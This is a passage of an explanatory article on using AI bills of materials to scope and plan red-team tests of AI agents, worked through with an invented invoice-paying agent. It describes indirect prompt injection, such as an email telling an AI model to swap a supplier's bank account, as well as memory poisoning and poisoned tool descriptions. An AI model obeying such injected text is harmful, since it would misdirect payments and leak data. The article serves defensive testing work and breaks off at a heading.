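# Using an AI bill of materials to scope red-team tests of AI agents

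## AI agents, red-team engagements and component inventories

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts of an AI system: its models, datasets, tools, data stores and supporting software. It extends the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which companies and governments already use to track the code in ordinary programs. A red team is a group of testers who attack a system, with its owner's permission, the way a real adversary would. Red teams have recently begun to attack AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Much of the harm an agent can do comes from what its owner has connected to the model, so testers need to identify those connections early. An AI bill of materials, where one exists, may already list them.

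### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. As the deployer, the company would also commission any test of the agent. An employee types a request to pay the invoices that came in this week.

The message goes first to the host, the application that contains the agent and coordinates everything else. The host combines the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's message and a description of each available tool into one text for the model. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or creates a payment. To use a tool, the model produces a short structured output with the tool's name and the values to pass to it, such as `search_mail` with the word "invoice" and a start date. The host's software then acts on that output, because the model cannot run tools itself.

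Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a connection standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent. It can run on the same machine as the host or elsewhere on the internet, where another company may operate it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. In the example, the host passes the model's output to the client for the mail server, which sends a request containing the method (`tools/call`), the tool's name and its arguments. In earlier versions of the protocol, a connection began with a handshake and could keep a session open. The Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) removed both, so each request is now independent of the others.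 It also moved the method and tool name into the HTTP headers, so that a gateway between client and server can authorise a call without reading the message body.

The mail server searches the mailbox and returns the text of, say, four messages. The mailbox is one of the agent's data stores, the places it reads from or writes to. The host adds the messages to the text the model has already received and runs the model again. The model might now output a call to a second server to look up a supplier's bank details, and after that a call to `create_payment` on a third. Someone may have to approve the payment first. The host can ask the employee, or the payment server can reply that it needs a confirmation, in which case the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary reply instead of another tool call.

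The damage the loop can do depends on the agent's authority, meaning its permissions, credentials, approval rules and degree of autonomy. If two companies built this agent from identical parts, a list of those parts alone would not show that one lets it pay any sum to anyone while the other caps payments at £500 and has a person approve each new payee.

Not all tools come through MCP. The programmer Willison (2026) recalls in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* that interest in the protocol faded once it was clear that an agent with terminal access could do most of the same things more flexibly. He has returned to MCP partly because its tools are easier to audit and control. In an inventory, an entry for `search_mail` gives the reader a fair idea of what the agent can do with it, whereas a single entry for a command-line shell covers every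 program on the machine and every address the machine can reach.

### How data comes to carry instructions

The model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the four emails as one sequence of text and computes its next output from all of it. The sequence has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers label the parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others. This helps, but the labels are also just text, and the weighting is a learned tendency that can fail.

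Now suppose a stranger sent one of the four emails, and it tells any AI assistant that reads it to replace the supplier's account number with another one. The model may well produce a tool call that does so. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the agent and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads. *AI security testing*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes much of the working guidance in this field, covers both kinds. In agents, the untrusted text typically comes in as tool output, such as text extracted from a PDF. The attacker is typically not the person using the system, and the employee who asked for the invoices may not notice the attack.

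MCP's separation between servers gives limited protection here. A server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so a malicious mail server cannot directly read the supplier database. But the host combines the results from all the servers in the text it gives to the model, so a sentence in an email can influence a call to the payment server. Security specialists look for attack paths like this one, which run from untrusted input, through private data, to an action with an effect outside the system. In the example, the path runs from the stranger's email through the supplier records to a bank transfer.

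OWASP concludes that an attacker's injected text can override a control that exists only in the system prompt. If the £500 cap is just a sentence in the prompt, it works only as long as the model follows it, whereas a check on the payment server enforces the cap whatever the model has read.

### What a red-team engagement is

A red-team engagement is an authorised, time-limited exercise in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. They usually start with a goal, such as moving money into an account they control, and try whatever might achieve it. They report each weakness they can demonstrate as a finding, with evidence, a severity and a remedy.

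People sometimes confuse a red-team engagement with two cheaper activities, vulnerability scans and model benchmarks. A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known flaws, such as an outdated library or an open port. A scanner might report that the mail server runs an old version of some package, but it will not test whether a persuasive email leads to a payment. A model benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. It can show how often the model follows injected instructions under standard conditions, which is useful when choosing a model, but it does not include this company's mailbox, credentials or approval rules. An engagement tests the model, the software and the company's setup together, and it costs more because people have to analyse that particular system.

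OWASP's pages differ somewhat on how far AI red teaming should depart from traditional red teaming. *AI Red Teaming* sharply contrasts a traditional team, which tries to break in, with an AI red team, which tries to make the system violate the limits set for it. It says an AI red teamer "does not run a port scan". *AI security testing* recommends combining the two approaches, since an MCP server may have ordinary web flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands into an input field. Combining them seems clearly right for agents, because the tool servers are normal software, and an attacker who can break into the payment server directly doesn't need to manipulate the model.

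Unlike in older testing, the same attack on an AI agent can fail nine times and work the tenth, because a model's output varies from run to run. OWASP therefore asks testers to repeat their attacks and report success rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also asks them to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, which requires knowing what those are.

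Before testing starts, the deployer and the testers agree on a written scope that states what the testers may attack, by what means and to what end. The scope matters legally as well as practically, because attacking a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries. The rules of engagement set the conditions of the work. For the invoice agent, they might require testers to use a dummy bank account, send hostile mail only to a test mailbox, stop and telephone a named person if they come across real customer data, and leave the live system alone at the end of the month. A deployer can give permission only for what it controls, so if another company runs the server with the bank details, that company has to agree too.

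### The eight phases in OWASP's manual

OWASP has published guidance on this work since at least January 2025, when its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divided it into four areas to examine: model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases of work in order.

Public comment on the manual appears to have closed. The security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described it on 1 July 2026 as a draft open for comments, and OWASP released Version 1.0 on 20 October without inviting further comments. The phase names below come from OWASP's October release, but the descriptions follow NeuralTrust's account of the July draft, so some details may have changed.

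1. Planning. The parties define objectives, assemble people with the right mix of skills and set the rules of engagement. The draft called this phase "Planning & Scoping".
2. Reconnaissance. The testers gather intelligence about the target's design, behaviour and defences. They may, for instance, infer which family of models powers it from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. Attack surface mapping. They chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows, its guardrails and its trust boundaries (the places where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one). They then lay catalogues of known threats over the map, and the result is a concrete test plan.
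4. Exploitation. They attack. The techniques include prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety behaviour), poisoned training data or documents, and instructions hidden in images, audio or generated code.
5. Persistence. They find out whether a compromise can outlast one chat session, for example by corrupting the agent's memory or tools, and whether they can push the agent into actions that should be off limits to it.
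6. Impact assessment. They measure the consequences: which data they exposed, how far the damage would spread, and how severe it is on a consistent scale.
7. Reporting. They score the results so that others can reproduce them, with measures such as the attack success rate, and write them up separately for executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. Remediation. They pair each confirmed exploit with a way of detecting it, and the developers add the successful attacks to their automated tests so that an old hole does not quietly reopen.

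Scoping belongs to the first phase, but the testers do not map the system until the third. OWASP's general approach to AI security testing follows the same order, with objectives and scope as the first step and understanding the system as the second. Taken literally, this order means the two sides sign an agreement about what to attack before the testers have worked out what is there. They therefore need another description of the system at the first meeting. It could come from an architecture diagram, an engineer's memory or an inventory, which the software industry already has some experience with.

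### The software bill of materials

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients" for software. CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The list is nested because components contain other components. For example, a payroll program includes a reporting library, which includes a logging library. An SBOM's main security use is narrow. When someone announces a flaw in a component, an organization can check whether it runs that component.

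The standard example is Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to write log messages. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in it. An attacker who could get a certain string into a log, perhaps by typing it into a login form, could make the library fetch code from an address in the string and run it. Like prompt injection, the attack turned text that a program was supposed to handle as data into a command. The library's maintainers issued a first fix within days, but finding the library took much longer because it was inside a huge number of products, often as part of another library. Many organisations did not know whether they had it, so their staff searched disks and wrote to suppliers. They could have looked it up if they had had a complete, current SBOM for every product.

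The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had published the government's first minimum elements for an SBOM a few months earlier, on 12 July 2021. CISA and 17 partner agencies, from countries including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, replaced that text on 29 July 2026, after a draft in August 2025. The new text describes what organisations should ask for and what producers should supply, but creates no legal requirement of its own.

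The 2021 elements covered only top-level dependencies, so a copy of Log4j buried deeper would not show up. The 2026 elements cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude from a component's absence that a newly reported flaw in it does not affect them. That is a demanding standard, because one omission can make that conclusion false. Authors must now also distinguish what they do not know from what they are withholding, and state at what stage they generated the list, since a list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program. Each component gets a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that recipients can check whether their file is the one listed. Every new version of the software should come with a new SBOM.

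The list also has a place for its author's digital signature, which shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is accurate. CISA leaves accuracy and completeness outside the minimum elements, and suggests that organisations can check them with tools that analyse the finished program for unlisted components. The 2026 text covers AI only briefly. The minimum elements apply to AI because it is software, but they may miss some of its components. For those, CISA points to separate guidance that it issued with its G7 partners in May 2026.

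### The list as the first document a red team asks for

Under the proposed approach, the red team would ask for the agent's bill of materials before anyone signs the scope. One reason to do this is that testers need most of its contents anyway. OWASP tells them to begin by listing the agents, the orchestrators (the software that coordinates them), the tools, the data sources, the trust boundaries and every surface that takes outside input. A good inventory would provide much of this information on the first day, and the testers could use the time saved for attacks.

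An AI bill of materials would also help the invoice agent's testers set the scope. If it listed a model, three MCP servers, a mailbox and a supplier database, they could ask who operates each server, request a test mailbox and a dummy bank account, and get the outside operator's permission in time for the test.

But a red team needs more information than SBOMs were developed to provide. The testers want to know what an outsider can make the agent do, which depends on which parts are present, how they connect and what authority the agent has. The testers also rely on the deployer's list being complete at the point when they are least able to check it. If the payment server is missing from the list, they will probably leave it out of the scope too, and so fail to test the one tool that moves money.

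## What an AI bill of materials records about an agent

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the components of an AI system, with each one's identity, version, origin and any dependencies on other components. Official texts usually call it an "SBOM for AI". The most detailed official description of its contents is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which CISA and its partners in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. Its elements are recommendations, and the group left them open to revision.

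Official definitions differ slightly on which components count. The G7 group refers to the components "used in building an AI system", whereas ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by France's cybersecurity agency, refers to the components deployed within it. A red team testing an agent needs to know the deployed components, because an administrator may connect the payment server months after a developer finishes building the invoice agent.

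### How it differs from an SBOM, a model card and an asset register

An ordinary SBOM for the invoice agent would list its code: the orchestration library, the packages it depends on, and any MCP servers the company installed on its own machines. It would probably not mention the model. If another firm runs the model, the company has no model file, only an address to which the host sends text. An AIBOM adds models and datasets, and can also list outside services. The company still needs the SBOM because the G7 group designed its AIBOM elements to supplement the general SBOM elements.

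A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training, test results and known weaknesses. It can help testers choose attacks, for instance if the developer reports that the model is easier to mislead in long documents. Every customer gets the same card, so it contains nothing about this company's mailbox or payment limits. An AIBOM can link to the card.

An asset register is an organisation's list of the systems it runs. The invoice agent might have one row with its name, its owner in the finance department and a note that the business depends on it. Testers can use that row to find out whom to contact. A register can also show that a company runs eleven agents when its security team knew of three, which an AIBOM for a single agent cannot do. But even an excellent register may not record which tools each agent can call.

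### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 group sorts its elements into seven clusters. There are 50 elements in all, and 23 of them describe models and datasets.

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents | Use in planning a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list's author, date and signature, the software that produced it, and the stage at which it ran | Shows how old the list is and whether it predates deployment |
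| System-level properties | 9 | Components, version, data flow, data usage, inputs and outputs, intended application | Shows where text enters and where output goes |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training, limitations, licence | Identifies the model under test |
| Datasets | 10 | Content, origin, sensitivity, hash, licence | Shows where sensitive data may be |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list | Names libraries, frameworks and perhaps tools |
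| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy, links to vulnerability databases | Names the defences that testers will meet |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operational figures such as uptime | Gives earlier robustness results for comparison |

System data flow, in the second cluster, is probably the most useful element for a red team. The G7 group's examples include input and output endpoints, the source and destination of each flow, the interfaces of external services, and the protocols that multiple agents use to communicate. A full entry for the invoice agent would show that strangers' emails reach the model, that the model's output reaches the payment server, and which outside services are involved. However, the element can be a description, a link or a reference, so a deployer could fill it in with either a precise list of connections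 or a link to an old diagram.

The neighbouring element, system data usage, covers matters such as whether the system logs its inputs and whether anyone uses them to improve the model. Testers should know this before they put realistic customer records into an attack.

Testers can use the model's name, identifier and version to confirm that they are attacking the model the company uses in production. If the company runs the model itself, they can also check the model file against its listed hash.

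The G7 group barely mentions tools, which do most to determine the damage an agent can cause. The phrase "tools used by the AI system" comes last in a list of six examples under infrastructure software, after firmware, package managers, third-party libraries, frameworks and runtime environments, and the group does not define it. Among these examples, it could mean functions that the model can call, such as `create_payment`, or software that engineers use to keep the system running. A deployer could list only the latter and reasonably believe the entry was complete, so testers should ask for callable functions by name.

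The agent's data stores have a similar problem. The dataset cluster covers data used over the life of a model, and its examples are mostly about training and evaluation. The mailbox that the invoice agent reads wasn't used to train the model, so it fits better under system components, where the group gives databases as an example. But that element has no field for how sensitive the contents are or who can write to them. Testers especially need to know who has write access, because anyone who can write to a store that the agent reads can try an indirect prompt injection.

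The metadata cluster is worth reading first because it includes the stage at which the author made the list. For example, a program that read the agent's source code in March could not have found a server that an administrator connected in June.

### Unknown values and the missing autonomy field

The G7 group wants gaps in certain fields to be explicit. The list's author should mark a version as unknown if the producer of the system or model doesn't provide one, and mark a model's hash as unknown if the author can't access the model file.

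Both rules probably apply to the invoice agent. Suppose it calls a hosted model by an alias, a fixed name that the provider can redirect to a newer model at any time. The company may not know which version answered on a given day, and it cannot compute a hash because it doesn't have the model file. Marking both the version and the hash "unknown" is then correct and useful to the testers. An attack that succeeds on Monday may fail on Thursday because the provider has changed the model, so testers should record the time of each attempt and any version label the provider returns.

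These particular rules cover only versions and hashes. A blank entry for tools could mean that the agent has no tools or that nobody checked. A red team can extend CISA's general rule on unknown and withheld information to such entries by asking the deployer to write "none", "unknown" or "withheld" instead of leaving them blank.

The most important omission for agents is an element for a system's level of decision-making or autonomy. The G7 group recognised that the subject was becoming more relevant with agentic AI and that such an element could help people assess the impact of a damaging compromise. It decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. This is understandable in a text that seven governments had to agree on, but it leaves out whether the agent can finish a harmful action before a person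 sees it, which a red team needs to know early.

Some of an agent's authority could still appear under security controls, where the examples include access controls, role-based access and API authentication. But these examples name types of control without specifying what the agent is allowed to do. The entry "role-based access" would apply both to an agent whose role can only read invoices and to one whose role can pay them.

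### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express

The G7 group describes what information to include and leaves the file format to others. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which began as an OWASP project, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. Software can reliably check and compare only the fields that the format defines. Anything else goes into free text or custom labels, which each author may write differently.

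Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers software and hardware components, services, dependencies and machine learning models. Models and datasets are types of component. Services are a separate category, which CycloneDX's *Specification Overview* describes as external interfaces that the software may call, with fields for their addresses and authentication requirements. The invoice agent's model and orchestration library would therefore be components. Its mail server could be a service if another company runs it, or an application if it runs on the company's own machine.

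CycloneDX can record an MCP server, but it has no entry type made for one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) compares a proposed set of agent fields with CycloneDX and finds native equivalents for a tool's name and version, but none for the tool's permissions or the hash of the system prompt.

Authors can work around this with CycloneDX's generic properties, which are pairs of names and values. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, a draft, does so for an invented finance agent. Its web search tool has a property named `scope` with the value `read-only`, and its Python interpreter has one named `sandbox` with the value `true`. People can read these properties easily, but a program can compare them across two suppliers' inventories only if both suppliers chose the same names and values. The draft also labels each tool as a component of type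 `tool`, which CycloneDX 1.6 does not define, so a strict validator would reject the file.

CycloneDX 2.0, announced for autumn 2026 with Ecma's approval expected in December, should bring the inventory close to what a red team would ask for. It separates declared behaviour (what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve an action) from observed behaviour (what the delivered system does). But everything new in 2.0 is optional, so a deployer could produce a valid inventory that contains nothing about the agent's authority.

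SPDX organises its fields into profiles for different subjects, including one for AI and one for datasets. The International Organization for Standardization lists version 3.0 as a draft standard (ISO, 2026). The AI profile has an autonomy field that records whether the system can decide or act without human involvement. Its possible values are yes, no and no assertion. For the invoice agent, the value would be "yes" whether it could pay £5 or £5 million without approval.

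SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only, and warned that some features may change or disappear before the final release. The candidate adds a profile for services, which Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, presents as a response to cloud systems for which a list of packages is insufficient. The profile covers, for example, available services, subscription terms and deployment configuration, which would suit an MCP server that another company hosts. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles, put the security of agentic AI within the scope of the next candidate. For now, then, SPDX also requires a general-purpose entry for an MCP server and has no dedicated field for a tool's permissions.

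### One mail server, three levels of authority

Suppose three companies install the same version of a mail server, with the same hash. It offers two tools, `read_mail` and `send_mail`. The first company gives the server a credential that can only read messages. The second gives it a credential that can also send them, and sets the host to send messages without asking anyone. The third grants the same permissions as the second but requires an employee to approve each message.

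As with the £500 payment cap, a list of components would not show the difference. Adding the tools' names would not show it either, because the server advertises `send_mail` to each agent, even though at the first company the call fails when it reaches the mail provider.

The three tests would be quite different, though. At the second company, one hostile email might make the agent forward private messages to a stranger. At the first, the testers would have to find another way to get the data out. At the third, much of the work would be checking whether the approval screen shows the full recipient address and whether an employee who approves two hundred messages a day still reads it.

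Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that MCP servers declare the inputs and outputs of their tools but not the system resources they need. Querying a server therefore doesn't reveal everything it can do. A server that offers file search might also run arbitrary shell commands, and the protocol has no mechanism to detect or prevent this.

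An agent's authority is also harder to record than its components. It depends on the credential, the host's approval settings and the tool server's own checks, and different people may manage each. An administrator can widen a credential in a minute without changing the software, so a rule that requires a new inventory only with each new software version would not cover this change.

### AgentRiskBOM

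*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) is the most developed attempt to record an agent's authority. It proposes an additional layer that concentrates on what the agent may do and refers to existing inventories for software and model details.

AgentRiskBOM has ten groups of fields. The identity group records the agent's owner, purpose, environment and business importance, and the model group includes the model's provider and version. The prompt group uses hashes, so a company can show that a prompt has changed without disclosing its text. The tool group records each tool's source, description, permissions, side effects and risk tier. The memory and data group covers document sources, data classification and how long the agent keeps what it stores. Orchestration fields include the maximum number of steps, network access and any sandbox. The autonomy and authority group covers the autonomy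 level, the approval rules and the emergency stop. The last three groups cover delegation between agents, logs, and the origin of the inventory itself. Whoever fills in the inventory can mark a field as unknown or not applicable.

Dutta and Moharir filled in this schema for 13 documented open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands, Cline and MetaGPT. All 13 files passed the automatic format check, and on average more than 75% of the fields in each group had values for every type of agent. This suggests the schema is practical to complete. However, the agents were public projects, and many of the facts that matter most in a red-team test, such as the reach of a credential or who approves a payment, don't exist until a particular company sets up an agent.

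They then compared AgentRiskBOM with three older kinds of inventory on 16 dimensions, giving one point for each dimension covered natively and half a point for each covered partially. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, while an ordinary SBOM scored 1.0 and an AI-BOM scored 1.5. An ML-BOM, which is a machine learning inventory with more detail about training data, scored 2.0.

The gap in scores was largely due to the choice of dimensions. Dutta and Moharir designed both the schema and the dimensions used to score it. They gave every older format zero on 13 of the 16 dimensions, which cover features such as tools, approval gates and logs. On the other three, which cover software, models and datasets, AgentRiskBOM scored 1.0 and the ML-BOM 2.0. Two of the 13, a "forensic readiness score" and a comparison of versions by risk, are calculations that a program performs on an inventory rather than information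 that an inventory records.

Their baseline score for AI inventories is also low compared with what the G7 elements, published a month earlier, would earn. An inventory that followed those elements would get full points for software, models and datasets, and arguably half points for tools, external services and communication between agents. Its total would be 4.5, about three times the score for an AI-BOM but still far short of 14. The older formats lack fields for authority, as Chu's comparison with CycloneDX also found, but the exact scores are a poor measure of how much is missing.

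Dutta and Moharir wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as tool poisoning, credential misuse and missing approval. For each category, they specified the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk, then checked which inventories had those fields. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 20.9% for an AI-BOM and 10.5% for an SBOM. The same two people chose AgentRiskBOM's fields and decided which fields were necessary, so its perfect score is unsurprising. They ran no live attacks, so the study does not show that testers find more weaknesses with an AgentRiskBOM than without one.

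For the third experiment, Dutta and Moharir randomly changed each agent's file up to three times, for 33 changes in all. A change might add a tool, broaden a permission, remove an approval gate or disable logging. Their comparison program detected all 33 and classified each correctly. This shows that the program works when somebody has recorded the change. If an administrator broadens a permission without updating the file, the program can't detect it. They acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

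They also calculated a risk score for each agent from its autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, its memory and the weakness of its controls. AutoGPT had the highest score, 71 out of 100. To see how much the formula mattered, they scored the agents again with different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Each method also gave every agent one of five labels, such as "Moderate" or "High", but the labels matched for only six of the 13 agents (46%). A red team could reasonably use the ranking to decide which of a company's agents to test first, but it should not skip an agent because it is labeled "Moderate". The ranking has not been checked against real incidents or attacks, since both formulas start from the same declared facts.

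They also rated how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from each agent's records. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6 out of 100, while agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. If these scores are close to typical, testers should decide before the engagement how they will record tool calls. Otherwise they may cause a harmful action and be unable to show which email led to it.

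### Other inventories proposed in 2026

Chu's proposal, the Agent Bill of Materials, is smaller. It has fields for the model, the system prompt, the starting state of the memory, each tool or MCP server, and the software packages. An example entry for a file server lists the permissions `read:/data` and `write:/tmp`, so a tester can try writing outside `/tmp`. When a hosted model's hash is unavailable, Chu suggests that the provider issue a signed certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of its service. The deployer would have to trust the provider, but could record the certificate instead of "unknown". Chu released a schema and a program that validates files against it, but left automatic generation of the inventory to future work.

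Bhardwaj proposes an Agent Skill Bill of Materials for agent skills, which are third-party extensions that give an agent new abilities. It uses the CycloneDX format and lists each skill's declared capabilities, dependencies, known vulnerabilities and trust score. Bhardwaj's software also analyses a skill's code and configuration to see whether it could exceed its declared capabilities. The proposal is unusual in checking declared authority before anyone relies on it. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the software raised no false alarms and had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and detection, of 96.15%, which implies that it missed 20 malicious skills. A clean result might therefore justify testing a skill later, but not leaving it out of the test.

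The Semantic MCP-BOM from *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) labels the tools within a tool server. Tools that return protected data are sources, and tools that act on the outside world are sinks. It also marks parameters an attacker would want to control, such as a message's recipient. Other fields cover validation, logging and where the server enforces a policy. In the invoice agent, `read_mail` would be a source and `create_payment` a sink, with the bank account as a high-risk parameter. Testers could use these labels to look for attack paths.

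The researchers tested the value of these extra fields by removing them. Their automatic checks looked for four kinds of developer mistake, such as missing validation, in 24 cases, 12 of which contained a mistake. With only a list of components, the checks found none of the 12, and adding each tool's input format did not help. With the semantic fields, they found all 12 but also raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 clean cases. The checks failed on the smaller inventories partly because they need fields those inventories lack. The false alarms may matter more in practice. Testers who receive such an inventory should investigate its warnings before treating them as findings.

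*MCP Pitfall Lab* also includes real attack runs, which makes it possible to compare the inventory's estimate of risk with what happened. The researchers calculated residual risk as:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted count of dangerous features, and control coverage is the fraction of them that explicit controls address. When the researchers added controls to a document-processing server, coverage rose from 0.125 to 0.70 while exposure stayed at 18, so the residual risk fell from 15.75 to 5.40. However, in a small set of attack runs on the same workflow, the success rate rose from 8.3% to 25%. For an email workflow, residual risk fell from 10.50 to 4.20 and attack success fell from 33.3% to zero. These were a few dozen runs with older models, so the exact rates mean little. Still, the inventory for the document server recorded more controls and a lower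 risk while the agent became easier to attack, and the researchers found this out only by attacking it.

Two further proposals record the skills an agent uses. The SkillBOM in *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) links each skill to the packages and external services it uses, and can exchange data with both SPDX and CycloneDX. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a Skill-BOM that records which skills took part in a single run and their versions. This record would help testers after an attack, when they need to explain which skill contributed to a result, while an inventory of everything installed would help them beforehand.

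*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) uses "agentic AIBOM" to mean an inventory that AI agents build and update, even if the system it describes is not an agent. Because such names can be confusing, a red team should ask which fields the file contains when a deployer says it has an AIBOM.

### An inventory for the invoice agent

The table below is an inventory for a fuller version of the invented invoice agent, in which a single accounts server handles the ledger, supplier records and payments. The middle column has the kind of information a component list provides, and the last column adds authority. Each tool has its own row because two tools on the same server can differ greatly in what they allow.

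To fill in the last column, the company would have to consult several people. The mail administrator knows what the mail credential gives access to, the accounts provider knows whether its server enforces the payment limit, and the developer knows what the agent may write to its memory. Until the testers have tried these limits, the entries are the company's claims.

| Component | Component record | Authority |
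|---|---|---|
| Language model | Hosted by its provider; called by alias; version and hash unknown | Chooses which tools to call and with what values; has no credentials of its own |
| Mail server: `read_mail` | MCP server, version 2.3, run by the company | Reads the whole invoices mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone |
| Mail server: `send_mail` | Same server and version | Sends to any address without approval |
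| Accounts server: `read_ledger` | MCP server, version 1.8, run by an outside provider | Reads all ledger entries; cannot change them |
| Accounts server: `read_supplier` | Same server and version | Reads all supplier records, including bank details |
| Accounts server: `create_payment` | Same server and version | Pays up to £500 without approval; above that, an accounts clerk must approve |
| Contract index: `search_contracts` | Document index, run by the company | Searches all supplier contracts; cannot add or change them |
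| Memory store | Database, run by the company | Reads and writes without approval; keeps entries between sessions |
| Orchestration library | Open-source package, version 4.1, hash recorded | Runs inside the host and can use the host's credentials |

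## Turning the inventory into a test plan

A red team can turn the invoice agent's inventory into a test plan in six steps:

1. Take each component in turn.
2. Ask who can influence what goes into it and what its output can affect.
3. Assign the families of tests that suit that type of component.
4. Join the components into attack paths.
5. Rank the paths by how much the agent's authority would let an attacker do.
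6. Write test cases for the highest-ranked paths, each with a condition for passing or failing.

The first three steps follow OWASP's advice to list an agent's parts before testing and then test every surface that takes outside input. The other three add rules that researchers and companies published in 2025 for spotting dangerous combinations of tools.

### Who can influence each component

Anyone with an email address can influence the output of `read_mail`, which can affect every later tool call, including a bank transfer through `create_payment`. Fewer people can influence the output of `search_contracts`, since an attacker would have to be a supplier or get a document into the contract files some other way.

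A list of components rarely includes this information, so the testers have to ask for it. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, by the practitioner devansh, gives more than 80 questions to settle before a test. Those about a document index include who controls what goes in and whether testers may plant documents. Those about tools include what permissions each tool has and how the developers validate its output before using it. The person who can answer may be well outside the AI team, such as whoever files the contracts at the invoice company.

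### Tests for each type of component

Testers can use two published lists to check that they have not missed a kind of attack. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks specific to agents and links most of them to a real incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives test procedures in twelve categories. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an online summary, lists the tests in each category.

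Neither list follows the layout of an inventory, so the match in the table below is approximate.

| Component | Tests | OWASP agentic Top 10 | Cloud Security Alliance category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether text in an email or document can override its instructions; whether results change with the model version | Goal hijack; rogue agents | Goal and instruction manipulation; hallucination exploitation |
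| Tool | Misuse of a permitted call; permissions wider than the task needs; unsafe parameters, such as a free choice of recipient | Tool misuse; unexpected code execution | Authorization and control hijacking; critical system interaction |
| MCP server | Poisoned tool descriptions; hostile results; ordinary software flaws | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain and dependency attacks |
| Data store | Planted content; leakage between users | Memory and context poisoning | Knowledge base poisoning |
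| Memory | Whether a planted entry still affects the agent in a later session | Memory and context poisoning | Memory and context manipulation |
| Credentials | Everything that each credential can reach | Identity and privilege abuse | Authorization and control hijacking; impact chain and blast radius |
| Libraries | Known vulnerabilities, and whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code | Supply chain vulnerabilities; unexpected code execution | Supply chain and dependency attacks |

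Testers should test the model with both single messages and long conversations, because OWASP warns that an agent that resists one hostile message may comply after ten. They should also repeat a few of these tests whenever the provider moves the alias to a new version.

The quickest tests of tools and credentials bypass the model. A tester can send a £501 payment request directly to the accounts server and check whether it requires approval.

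Servers and libraries need conventional security testing, which has been effective at finding flaws in agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes AgentFuzz, a program that runs an agent's code on many generated inputs. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents, including SQL injection and command injection, and 23 of the flaws have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

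If testers plant a contract containing a hostile instruction in a data store and the agent doesn't follow it, the model may have ignored the instruction, or the index may never have returned the contract. OWASP therefore advises putting the document through the real filing process and confirming that a search retrieves it before testing how the model responds. Testers should also query the index directly with another user's credentials. If it returns documents that this user should not see, the store has failed the test, even if the model then does not use them.

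Memory needs tests that span several sessions. Testers will probably have to write their own, because none of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers evaluated attacks that build up across sessions. One such attack that Chu covers used only ordinary queries to put hostile entries into an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate.

Some categories don't belong to any component. OWASP's list also includes insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and exploitation of people's trust in an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's categories include loss of human oversight, attacks through multi-agent coordination, resource exhaustion and untraceable actions. The invoice agent works alone, so its testers can skip communication between agents. They still need to test the accounts clerk's approval and the logs, which a plan built only from the component rows would omit.

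### Why combinations matter

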